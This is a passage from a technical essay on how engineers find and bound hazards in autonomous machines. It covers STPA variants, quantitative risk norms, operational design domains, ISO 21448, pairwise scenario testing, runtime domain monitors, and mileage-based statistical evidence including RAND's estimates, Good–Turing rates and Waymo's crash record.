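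Type III is closest to the machine in the 2010 argument. One of Diemert and Weber's examples is an unmanned underwater vehicle that generates and checks its own configurations during a mission. They found 45 unsafe control actions for it. In one scenario, the vehicle relies on an inaccurate model of how speed affects its sensors, so it goes too fast and records bad data. The analysis can show that the vehicle might choose an unsafe configuration and identify possible reasons, but it can't list the unsafe configurations because they don't exist until the vehicle generates them.

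The third step needs only the structure of monitors and planners, which can be well defined even when the system's future behaviour is unknown. But Diemert and Weber's version assumes this division of functions, and they warn that it may not apply to systems built differently. The 60 scenarios for the underwater vehicle are also only a sample. The possible causes multiply so quickly that Diemert and Weber listed just one or two scenarios to illustrate each unsafe action.

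The first step is just as important, because the later steps look for causes of hazards that the analyst has already named. For the underwater vehicle, these hazards were getting too close to the terrain, missing data and inaccurate data. None of them covers hitting a diver or a boat. The omission did no harm, because Diemert and Weber were testing a method on a published example, not certifying a vehicle. But even a complete search for the causes of those three hazards would not have corrected it. An environmental survey probably would have, since its heading for agents covers divers and boats.

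### A frequency budget for each kind of harm

*The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) argues that the car industry's hazard analysis and risk assessment doesn't suit a driverless car, partly because the number of driving situations to consider is "virtually infinite" and partly because how often the car meets a situation depends on its own driving decisions.

Suppose a fault limits a car's braking to 4 metres per second squared. For human drivers, analysts can estimate from driving statistics how often they need to brake harder than that. A driverless car that detects the fault can slow down and leave a longer gap. If its designers also programmed it to treat braking above 3 as uncomfortable, it will rarely need to reach 4. Its exposure to the danger therefore results from its design, so using that exposure as an input to the analysis would be circular.

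Warg and colleagues instead begin with harm, dividing the consequences of incidents into classes, from frightening somebody to killing somebody, and setting a maximum frequency for each. They then sort every possible incident into types by who is involved and, for collisions, by impact speed. Each type gets a safety goal with its own maximum frequency. For example, the car must not exceed a stated frequency of collisions with pedestrians and cyclists at speeds under 10 km/h.

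The types can be defined to be exhaustive, because every collision involves something and happens at some speed. In one example, Warg and colleagues give pedestrians and cyclists three types: a close pass at more than 10 km/h, a collision below 10 km/h, and a collision between 10 and 70 km/h. The example still needs a type for collisions above 70 km/h, but that gap is much easier to notice than a missing driving situation.

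The permitted rates have to satisfy one condition for each class of consequence j:

Σ<sub>k</sub> f<sub>j,k</sub> < F<sub>j</sub>

where f<sub>j,k</sub> is the rate at which incidents of type k lead to consequence j, and F<sub>j</sub> is the limit for that consequence. The table shows how this works for the two types of collision, in events per million hours of driving. The figures are illustrative, though the 70:30 split of injuries in the first row follows an example by Warg and colleagues.

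| Collision with a pedestrian or cyclist | Permitted rate | Light injury | Moderate injury | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 km/h | 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 10 to 70 km/h | 2 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | | 4.3 | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| Limit | | 5 | 3 | 0.05 |

Injuries are within their limits, but deaths are twice what the norm allows. If the proportions stay the same, the designers must cut the permitted rate of faster collisions from two per million hours to less than one. A car could also meet all the limits even if most of the people it killed were children, perhaps because its sensors had more trouble with them. Warg and colleagues say that this would hardly be acceptable, so choosing the incident types is partly an ethical decision.

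The designers now have to show that faster collisions happen less than once per million hours. To do that, they need to know what could cause one, such as a child running out from between parked cars, low sun in a camera or a worn brake. Suppose the causes they have thought of account for 0.6 collisions per million hours, and one they have overlooked adds 0.7. The true rate is then 1.3, which is over the limit. The classification is still complete, since every collision from the overlooked cause belongs to one of the types, so the omission makes the frequency estimate too low rather than leaving a goal off the list.

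Warg and colleagues accept that engineers still have to analyse scenarios and that much of the complexity remains in the design work. Harper and Caleb-Solly are more critical of numerical safety targets in general. They point out that if analysts omit a contributing hazard, the targets will be wrong and the system less reliable than it needs to be.

The norm still has practical advantages. It counts harm from software mistakes, worn parts and sensor limitations towards the same limits, whereas the car industry has dealt with these causes under separate standards. It can also reveal causes that the analysis missed. If a household robot had a limit for poisonings, those caused by chlorine from mixed cleaning products would count towards it even if nobody had thought of chlorine. The estimate made before use would have left them out, but the maker would learn from a rising number of poisonings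 that something was missing.

### Which hazards did each method miss?

To compare these methods properly, researchers would need a reference list of known hazards to check which ones each method missed. Most of the inventors didn't have one. Diemert and Weber tested whether analysts could apply their method, but not whether it found more hazards than ordinary STPA. They can't rule out that different analysts would get widely different results, and they suggest a controlled trial in which one group uses the original method and another uses the adapted one.

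*Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, a study by Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues for the Queensland mining industry, compared four methods in three one-day workshops in 2021. Each workshop had eight or nine participants from the industry. The cases were driverless haul trucks, automated longwall mining underground and a remotely operated coal plant. In each workshop, participants spent about 75 minutes on each method. They started with HAZID, a general discussion of hazards, then used FMECA, a version of FMEA. They finished with SAfER, which examines how people make decisions, and STPA. Participants rated the methods from 1 to 5.

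| Method | Ease of learning | Overall effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| HAZID | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| FMECA | 3.63 | 3.70 |
| SAfER | 3.50 | 3.96 |
| STPA | 3.25 | 3.83 |

Hassall and colleagues compared the completed worksheets and found that the methods had identified similar information. They concluded that no method was effective alone and recommended combining parts of several. That seems reasonable, since participants thought HAZID was better for a broad survey and the others were better for detail. Participants also said that HAZID relied on knowledge of past events, which makes it harder to apply to new systems.

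The ratings are weaker evidence about missed hazards. The four averages for effectiveness differ by only about a quarter of a point. Participants always used the methods in the same order, so they had been discussing the same mine for most of a day when they reached STPA. SAfER scored highest even though no workshop produced a complete SAfER analysis. The study had no independent list of hazards to check the worksheets against, so a hazard that all four methods missed would not have affected any score.

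Two teams can estimate how many hazards they have missed by analysing the same system separately and comparing their lists. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all hazards, the total is about 100. Together the teams have listed 70, so about 30 remain unfound.

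This calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Two teams of engineers with similar training tend to think of the same hazards, which increases the overlap between their lists and makes the estimated total too low. If neither team knows that two cleaning products can react, comparing their lists won't reveal it.

Operating experience is a more independent reference. Diemert and Weber suggest comparing the causes an analysis identified with the hazardous events reported over the system's lifetime, though they say such studies are difficult in practice. Taylor examined how complete one risk analysis procedure was as a chemical plant was built and then run. A new kind of robot has no record of events until people have begun to live and work with it.

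## From 2016: limiting where a system may operate

It is easier to search for hazards in a small environment than in a large one. In 2016 the engineering society SAE International added the term "operational design domain", or ODD, to its standard vocabulary for driving automation. An ODD is a written statement of the conditions in which an automated system is meant to work. When those conditions are not met, the system should not start, and if it is already moving, it should bring itself to a safe stop.

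### What a domain lists

ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), a draft of the standard published in 2023 as ISO 34503, sorts operating conditions into three classes. Scenery elements, such as roads, junctions and bridges, stay in one place. Environmental conditions include weather, dust, light and radio connections. Dynamic elements are those that move, including the vehicle itself.

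Much of this structure comes from an earlier British specification, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), which distinguishes five kinds of roundabout and thirteen bands of wind speed. An annex gives the domain that the Capri project used for an off-road trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. With the Capri limits, a low-speed shuttle carrying visitors round a similar park would have the following domain.

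| Class | Inside the domain | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Shared paths, slopes, asphalt or paving slabs, cracks, shallow standing water | Public roads, car parks, gravel, potholes, ice, floods |
| Environmental conditions | Wind up to 15 m/s, rain up to 10 mm/h, light or moderate snow, day or night | Stronger wind, heavier rain, heavy snow |
| Dynamic elements | Vulnerable road users, animals, other traffic without motors | Not stated |

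The last cell matters if a gardener drives a van along the path. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes two ways of reading such a list, taken from a related industry standard. In restrictive mode, anything unlisted is outside the domain, so the shuttle would stop because of the van, while in permissive mode anything unlisted is inside, so the van counts as ordinary traffic. Restrictive mode is safer, provided the shuttle can tell a van from the things on its list.

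If a developer defines operating limits in broad terms, the system has to handle everything those terms include. Khastgir counts horse riders and people on mobility scooters as vulnerable road users, so a developer who allows that category needs a shuttle that can handle both.

A numerical limit can still be vague if the measurement period isn't specified. If rain falls at 40 mm/h for ten minutes and then stops, the shuttle stays within its limit when rain is averaged over the hour (under 7 mm/h), but far exceeds it when rain is measured minute by minute. Khastgir requires developers to state the period and area over which they measure rain, though the Capri text gives neither. BSI's *Operational design domain*, a later guide to applying ISO 34503, includes detailed examples of how to specify both.

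### A smaller world and its price

According to the 2010 argument, the analyst of an autonomous system has no definable environment to examine. The shuttle's developer can define one by limiting where the shuttle may operate. Simon Burton, then in charge of vehicle systems safety at the car supplier Bosch, explains in the University of York's *Staying safe in an uncertain world* how far to limit it. If the surroundings are too complex to analyse, or nobody can find a convincing argument that the vehicle is safe throughout them, the developers must narrow the domain until they can analyse it and make that argument.

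Like the fence around the casting robot, an exclusion also protects against hazards that nobody has listed. If the shuttle never drives on ice, engineers don't need to know everything that could go wrong there.

Limiting where a system may operate makes it less useful. A shuttle that stops in heavy rain strands its passengers when they most want a lift. Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*, observed that the highly automated vehicles then in service typically kept to fixed routes or low speeds. Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022), in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, reported that most automated driving systems under consideration for deployment depended on a carefully defined domain, and that specifying their behaviour was difficult even within that domain. For some machines, the limits may rule out too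 much of the work they are meant to do. A kitchen robot that worked only while the stove was cold would never set fire to the plastic bowl, but it could not help cook a hot meal.

The environment also can't be defined completely in practice. ISO's draft separates the design domain from the "target operational domain", the real place where the vehicle will drive, and acknowledges that no practical definition will cover everything in that place. Marko and colleagues go further, writing that every division of the surroundings into relevant and irrelevant parts is inherently wrong because anything physically possible can happen. For instance, a designer might leave out cyclists because they may not use motorways, but the vehicle could still meet one there. That is a good reason not to call the list of relevant things complete, but we shouldn't abandon the list, since a specification needs some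 such division to be finite, as Marko and colleagues accept.

### Harm when nothing has broken

A vehicle can still be dangerous inside its domain even when every part works. Burton gives the example of Volvo, which started testing its automated driving systems in Australia in 2017. The system could recognise deer and elk and predict their paths, but it could not handle the way kangaroos move.

The car industry's standard for such cases is ISO 21448, published in 2022. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality". *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on safety terminology, describes this as dealing with risk from functional insufficiencies, performance limits or foreseeable misuse, even when the system has not failed. ISO 26262 still covers malfunctions.

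ISO 21448 divides scenarios according to whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous, which gives four areas.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a walker crosses well ahead of the shuttle on a dry day | Area 2: low sun dazzles the camera as a walker crosses |
| Unknown | Area 4: something nobody thought of, which the shuttle would handle anyway | Area 3: something nobody thought of, which the shuttle would handle badly |

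Nobody can give a current example from area 3, because naming one moves it to area 2. "Unknown" here means unknown to the developers. Almost any Australian driver could have told Volvo about kangaroos, which Burton notes account for 90 percent of collisions between vehicles and animals in Australia.

Developers shrink area 2 by changing the design or narrowing the domain, then retesting the known scenarios. To shrink area 3, they search for unknown hazardous scenarios using long drives on real roads, simulations that vary the conditions at random, and data from vehicles already in use. Each one they find enlarges area 2 until a fix moves it to area 1.

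No test can measure the size of area 3 directly, so the standard accepts indirect evidence. The developer sets a criterion for the risk that may remain, such as causing no more harm than human drivers do, and derives a validation target from it, such as a number of hours of representative driving without a certain kind of dangerous behaviour. The standard prescribes no universal figure. If the vehicle meets the target, and the developer can justify both the target and the choice of tests, the result counts as evidence that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. A month of test drives without incident might mean that few unknown hazards are left, or that the drivers kept to familiar streets. Estimating the rate of events nobody has yet seen is a separate statistical problem.

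### Nine tests for a shuttle

Scenario-based testing is a more directed way of searching. In ISO's draft, testers start from the domain, add the desired behaviour of the vehicle and the behaviour of the traffic around it, and refine the result in stages. A functional scenario might be "a pedestrian steps out in front of the shuttle in the rain". A logical scenario gives ranges, such as rain of 0 to 10 mm/h and a walking speed of 1 to 2 metres per second. A concrete scenario picks one value from each range so that testers can run it. ISO also wants testers to test at and beyond the domain's boundary, for instance to check that the shuttle will not start on ice, and to measure how much of the domain the whole test set covers.

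The least demanding measure of coverage requires every listed value to appear in at least one test. Pairwise coverage requires every pair of values to appear together in at least one test, and full coverage requires every combination. For a continuous quantity such as rainfall, testers first divide the range into bands.

If the shuttle's testers consider four conditions with three values each, there are 81 combinations, but nine tests are enough to include every pair of values from different conditions.

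| Test | Rain | Light | Slope | Ahead of the shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Day | Level | Pedestrian |
| 2 | None | Dusk | Uphill | Dog |
| 3 | None | Night | Downhill | Cyclist |
| 4 | Light | Day | Uphill | Cyclist |
| 5 | Light | Dusk | Downhill | Pedestrian |
| 6 | Light | Night | Level | Dog |
| 7 | Moderate | Day | Downhill | Dog |
| 8 | Moderate | Dusk | Level | Cyclist |
| 9 | Moderate | Night | Uphill | Pedestrian |

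Moderate rain occurs with night in test 9 and with a downhill slope in test 7, and night occurs with a downhill slope in test 3. No test combines all three, although the shuttle would then need a long distance to stop and have a poor view of what is ahead. There are 108 ways to choose three of the conditions and give each a value, and the nine tests include only 36 of them.

As the number of conditions grows, testing only pairs saves more tests but leaves more combinations untested. Thirteen conditions with three values each have nearly 1.6 million combinations, while 15 tests can cover every pair of values. Marko and colleagues conclude that testing every combination is far too slow and expensive, so testers have to concentrate on typical ones. But some hazards depend on an unusual combination. Khastgir advises developers to consider heavy rain and strong wind together, whereas the Capri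 text sets a separate limit for each and so permits both at their maximum.

Even all 81 tests would miss the dog that runs under the shuttle after a ball, because the table records that a dog is present but not what it is doing. Here too, a coverage score of 100 percent shows only that the tests are complete relative to a model, in this case the table.

### The semantic gap

Testing compares the shuttle with its specification, which may be wrong. Burton and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between a system's intended and specified behavior. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) trace the gap to three sources.

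One difficulty is that the environment is complex and unpredictable. The shuttle's designers might specify a one-metre distance from every person and animal, but not think of the lead stretched across the path between a walker and a dog.

The system itself is another source, because its parts can interact in ways nobody could predict from each part alone. Rueß and Burton mention software updates and changes of operating mode. For example, an update might make the shuttle slow down in the rain, while an older rule treats any slow-moving shuttle as faulty and stops it on the path.

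Finally, people hand over to machines decisions that used to rely on intuition or ethical judgement, which nobody can fully write down. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a rule in the UK Highway Code that tells drivers who have overtaken to move back "as soon as you can but do not cut in". Learners discover what that means through practice. A machine needs a more explicit rule, but the right gap depends on the speeds, the weather and the other driver.

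Keeping the shuttle in a park simplifies its environment and removes some difficult decisions, such as when to pull in after overtaking a lorry. The restriction does not simplify the software, and may add to it, because the shuttle now needs functions that check whether it is still inside its domain.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper about software development by AI agents, argues that nobody can generally certify that there is no gap between a program's requirements and what people intend. Certification would require a model of the world that includes every condition that could affect whether the program does what people want. The alternative is a program that reproduces people's judgement about cases they haven't yet met, which remains an open problem. The same reasoning applies to vehicles, but it concerns only proof that no gap exists, and a gap that would be intolerable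 on a motorway may be small enough to accept for a slow shuttle in a park.

In practice, developers close gaps one at a time. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues argued in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (January 2026) that this makes vehicles steadily more complex. For instance, after automated vehicles failed to clear the way for emergency services, engineers began developing functions that recognise a siren, work out its direction and distinguish it from a fake. These functions don't help a vehicle stuck in wet concrete at a building site, which needs its own patch. Each patch adds another service or operating mode, so in Rueß and Burton's terms, patching for a complex environment produces a more complex system. Each patch also builds the engineers' knowledge of one case into the vehicle's structure. Ullrich and colleagues think this patching reduces the flexibility the vehicle needs for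 the next unlisted case.

The argument is plausible, but it rests on examples. Ullrich and colleagues don't measure how much complexity the patches add or how many new faults they cause, and a siren detector could easily prevent more harm than it causes. They favour replacing some of the fixed connections between software modules with learned ones that change with the context. This might help with unfamiliar situations, but it has a drawback that they partly acknowledge, because fixed interfaces let engineers check one module without rechecking the whole vehicle.

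A developer can sometimes avoid a patch by narrowing the domain. Khastgir lists roadworks among the conditions a domain can specify. If a developer excluded them, the vehicle would need no special function for wet concrete, but it would still have to recognise roadworks in time to stay out of them.

### Noticing the edge of the domain

ISO's draft requires the vehicle to track current conditions almost in real time and compare them with its domain. The vehicle should also foresee an exit from that domain early enough to slow down, hand over to a person or reach a minimal risk condition, such as a stop in a safe place. How to monitor each condition is outside the scope of both the draft and the published standard.

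Some conditions are easy to monitor. A gauge can measure the wind directly, and during trials Khastgir allows a safety operator or dispatcher to monitor conditions in place of the vehicle. Potholes and patches of ice are harder to monitor because a camera system has to recognise them.

Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested whether general-purpose AI models that interpret images could recognize driving conditions without special training. They collected ten images for each of 232 conditions, including road markings, signs, surface damage and weather. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified the right condition in 73 percent of images, and OpenAI's GPT-4o did so in 72 percent. The researchers consider this too inaccurate for a vehicle that relies on such a model alone, but good enough to help people check a route beforehand.

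Newer models have overtaken both, so the scores probably understate what is now possible. But the test was fairly easy, because each image showed its condition clearly and most were taken in daylight. A moving vehicle takes many images of the same thing, which helps if the errors are random but not if the model consistently fails to recognise, say, a flooded path. On a second set of images with broader categories, Gemini found 98 percent of the labelled items, but 29 percent of its detections were false alarms.

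Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured how much safety improves when a monitor checks that a system is within its permitted domain. Their system finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. It may operate only within a cone of approach positions and angles, in clear daylight with no fog or rain. Without a monitor, it made errors on 20.2 percent of 2,212 simulated images. A monitor that rejected images from outside the cone reduced this to 15.6 percent, but it also rejected images that the system had read correctly, which made up 15.9 percent of the total. Adding two more monitors, one for unusual images and one for signs of trouble inside the neural network, reduced errors to 10.5 percent but raised needless rejections to 31.1 percent. Dario and colleagues judge the resulting availability too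 low for safety-critical use.

The domain check couldn't detect fog, which is explicitly outside the domain, because the data included only the aircraft's position and angle and nothing about the weather. In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues added artificial fog to the images and tested the monitor for unusual images, which measures simple properties such as brightness. In total, it rejected 40 percent of images with the lightest fog, 79 percent with medium fog and 95 percent with the heaviest, compared with 19 percent of the original images. They chose a simple monitor to illustrate the principle, and a better one might do well in light fog too. Detecting light fog matters because an aircraft would often meet it first, when a warning leaves the most time to act.

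*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) rejects learned detectors, such as a neural network trained to detect fog, for identifying operating conditions because each would need its own training and safety assurance, including another operational design domain (ODD). It instead uses a fixed calculation to draw the boundary around recorded operating data. Engineers can analyse this calculation more easily than a learned detector, but it depends on the recordings containing the conditions that matter.

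Failing to detect that a vehicle has left its domain is serious because the safety argument assumes that the vehicle is inside it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that such a safety case can't guarantee safety outside the domain, and that some later safety cases try to cover operation there as well.

Detecting every exit from the operating domain would not remove the hazards inside it. In the runway experiment, about three-quarters of the errors remained after the monitor had rejected every image from outside the approach cone. The Capri domain allows "animals" without specifying which kinds. If Volvo had used the same wording in Australia, its car could have met a kangaroo without leaving its domain.

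## From 2016: using driven miles in place of complete analysis

A record of use covers both the hazards analysts listed and those they missed. If a car hits a kangaroo, the crash enters the record even if kangaroos were not on the hazard list. A long enough record might therefore show that a machine is safe even though its hazard analysis is incomplete. Rarer harms require longer records. The record must also come from the same machine that is being assessed, operating in the same conditions in which it will be used.

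### A million years of testing

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered software whose failure could crash an aircraft. The requirement could be as strict as a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. At that rate, one computer would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing, and 10,000 computers running at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

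Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to examine whether the trend of improvement, as programmers fix the faults that testing reveals, could also count as evidence. After programmers had removed one bug, the program failed on 98 percent of inputs, and after six, on 0.08 percent. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation requirement. But each remaining bug causes failures less often than the one before, so finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also concluded that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest".

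The target is easier for road traffic, because people crash cars far more often than airliners crash. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is one death in about 3.7 million hours of driving, so matching human drivers is roughly 2,700 times less demanding than meeting the aviation requirement.

### 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they met this target. If F is the probability of a death in one mile, the probability of driving one mile without a death is 1 − F. If the risk is the same in every mile, the probability of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)<sup>n</sup>. For 95 percent confidence, n must be large enough that a car with a death rate of F would have only a 5 percent chance of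 driving that far without a death.

(1 − F)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

If F is 1.09 per 100 million miles, n is about 275 million miles. Since ln(0.05) is close to −3, n is roughly 3/F. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. If one person died during that time, the fleet would need to drive about 435 million miles by the same reasoning.

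Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes much longer. If their true death rate were 20 percent lower, a fleet would need to drive 5 billion miles for a 50 percent chance of proving the difference, and 11 billion for an 80 percent chance. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) lists similar estimates from Mobileye (30 billion miles) and Volvo (5 billion), which assume different degrees of improvement. It argues that all these models rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes a method for records with zero to ten fatal crashes.

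Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing their cars. Test driving is more practical for assessing injury rates, because injuries are much more common than deaths. About 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that a car's injury rate was no worse than the 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles of human driving.

### Starting from a belief

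Bayesian inference can combine driving experience with developers' other evidence, from design reviews, simulations and track tests. The assessor first states a belief about the accident rate, called a prior, and updates it as the miles accumulate. However, an optimistic prior can determine the conclusion before the driving data is collected.

Researchers at City, University of London, developed conservative Bayesian inference to guard against this. Popov (2026) explains in a keynote talk, *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, that the method selects the prior to make the prediction cautious. In a simple version, the assessor commits to one belief and the method uses the worst case for everything else.

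Suppose an assessor is 90 percent confident that a car's death rate is no more than a tenth of the human rate. The worst case consistent with this belief is a 90 percent chance that the rate is exactly a tenth of the human rate and a 10 percent chance that it is just above the human rate. The odds that the car is no deadlier than a human driver then start at 9 to 1, and 95 percent confidence requires 19 to 1. The chance of driving 76 million miles without a death is 92 percent at the lower rate and 44 percent at the higher one, so such a record raises the odds to 19 to 1. The table repeats the calculation for other starting beliefs.

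| Confidence beforehand that the death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate | Miles without a death needed for 95 percent confidence that it is no worse than the human rate |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 300 million |
| 80 percent | 159 million |
| 90 percent | 76 million |
| 95 percent | None |

An assessor who starts out 50 percent confident that the vehicle meets the safety target needs no fewer miles than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, while one who starts at 95 percent needs none. The starting belief therefore needs good support. If the 90 percent comes from a hazard analysis, the assessor avoids 200 million miles of driving by trusting the list of hazards that the driving was supposed to make unnecessary. A better basis would be a record of how earlier versions performed after passing the same checks. If nine out of ten had met the target, 90 percent might be a reasonable starting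 point for the next version, provided it didn't differ too much from them.

Popov, who also works at City, thinks the method is often cautious in the wrong cases. In one of his examples, two accidents in 500 miles made its predictions too pessimistic to be of practical use. With no accidents, its predictions were slightly more optimistic than those of a model that took driving conditions into account.

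### Which miles?

Kalra and Paddock's formula treats a mile in heavy rain like a mile in sunshine. Popov instead divides the operational design domain into operating conditions. For each one, the assessor estimates the accident rate and the share of miles the car will drive in it. The overall rate is the average of these rates, weighted by share of miles.

This can raise the overall estimated accident rate even after driving without accidents. Popov gives an example with five conditions, in which the assessor expects the most dangerous to make up a tenth of the driving. Five cars then cover 500 miles without an accident, but about a quarter of those miles are in the most dangerous condition. The estimated accident rate falls in every condition, as it should. With Popov's starting figures, however, the overall estimate rises from about 2.3 to 2.5 accidents per thousand miles, because the cars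 are doing more dangerous driving than the assessor expected. A formula that counted only miles and accidents would have given a lower estimate after the same driving.

The fleet's average may also be wrong for a particular car. A taxi that works mostly at night in a hilly district has its own mix of conditions, though its accident rate can be estimated from the whole fleet's rate in each condition. The approach still needs a list of operating conditions, and if the list leaves out one that matters, such as low sun, the model averages over it much as Kalra and Paddock's formula does.

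### Surprises that rarely repeat

The discussion so far has assumed that the car stays the same as it gathers miles. In practice, engineers investigate each surprise and fix the cause, so a fleet should become safer as it drives. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that these fixes may achieve very little if the surprises come from a "heavy tail", meaning a very large number of types that are each extremely rare, rather than from a few common types.

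Two hypothetical fleets each meet one dangerous surprise per million miles. The first faces ten types of surprise, each occurring once per 10 million miles. After 50 million miles, it has met nearly all of them, and fixing those would remove about 99 percent of the danger. The second faces 100,000 types, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. After 50 million miles, it has also had about 50 surprises, but nearly all are of different types. Fixing them perfectly would reduce the rate of surprises by about 0.05 percent.

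The argument assumes that each fix deals with only one type. Better brakes, or a rule to slow down near anything the car can't identify, could handle thousands of types at once, including ones nobody has encountered. A heavy tail may also be tolerable if the total rate is low enough. The argument is mainly an objection to relying on one repair after another, and engineers can check from their own records how far it applies.

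They can do so with an estimate that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. The probability that the next observation will be of a new type is roughly the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. Removing a random observation eliminates its type from the record only if that type occurred once, so the share of observations whose type occurred once indicates how often a new observation brings a new type.

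Suppose a fleet records 200 surprises in 10 million miles:

- 60 types occurred once, giving 60 surprises.
- 25 types occurred twice, giving 50 surprises.
- 30 types occurred three times each, giving 90 surprises.

The Good–Turing estimate is 60/200, or 30 percent. The fleet had a surprise every 50,000 miles, so a new type should appear about every 167,000 miles. Even if engineers perfectly fixed all 115 types they had seen, about 30 percent of the surprises would remain. For the two fleets above, the estimate would be close to 1 percent and close to 100 percent, which distinguishes them even though both have had about 50 surprises.

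This gives developers some information about the unknown hazardous area of ISO 21448. It is arguably more useful than the estimate from two teams' hazard lists described earlier, because it predicts how often unlisted events will occur instead of how many kinds there are. But it doesn't indicate how harmful the next new type will be. It also depends on how people sort the events. If they file a kangaroo and a deer together as "animal", fewer types will have been seen exactly once, and the estimate will fall even though nothing on the road has changed. The estimate also applies only while the fleet keeps driving in similar places.

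### The record in 2026

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, has the most useful public record because it publishes its mileage. According to its safety page, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

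| Crash outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82 percent | 79 to 85 percent |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82 percent | 77 to 85 percent |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95 percent | 85 to 99 percent |

The counts are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals account for random variation in Waymo's count but treat the human rate as known. Even the smallest reduction consistent with each interval is large.

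The human crash rate is the more debatable half of the comparison. Waymo takes it from police records, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The weighting matters because crash rates differ between districts. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (2025), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, report that the company's early tests in San Francisco used areas with fewer crashes than the county average. After the commercial launch, demand took the cars to busier districts, where the expected crash rate for human drivers was over 30 percent above that average.

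Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent, instead of 82. The benchmark includes drunk and tired drivers, so it is suitable for comparing the cars with present traffic but can't establish whether they drive better than someone sober and attentive. The fact that Waymo's cars are newer than most explains little of the difference. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re studied insurance claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than those in recent models.

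An independent study reached a similar conclusion from fewer miles. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund, used federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts, which people seldom report, so the researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They concluded that only 22 percent of 736 crashes might have prompted such a call. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

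The 68 percent reduction has an interval of roughly 60 to 76 percent if the researchers' judgements are right. They found 81 percent fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure. Results varied by city, from 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35 percent fewer in San Francisco and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. The study used an independent method but relied on Waymo for the mileage. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Teoh and colleagues say reading every report by hand will become unsustainable as fleets grow.

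### From injuries to deaths

The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on these streets is strong. The evidence on deaths is much weaker, and Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it considers the mileage too small for a statistical comparison. Teoh and colleagues found no reports of fatal crashes in the period they studied. At the 2024 national rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, which Scanlon and colleagues give, human drivers would be expected to have about 0.6 deaths over the same 50 million miles, so they would also have had a better than even chance of none.

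Even if none of Waymo's crashes up to June 2026 had killed anyone, its 271.3 million miles would only support a claim that the death rate is below 1.10 per 100 million miles. That is barely under the national rate, which isn't a fair benchmark for city streets because it includes freeways and country roads.

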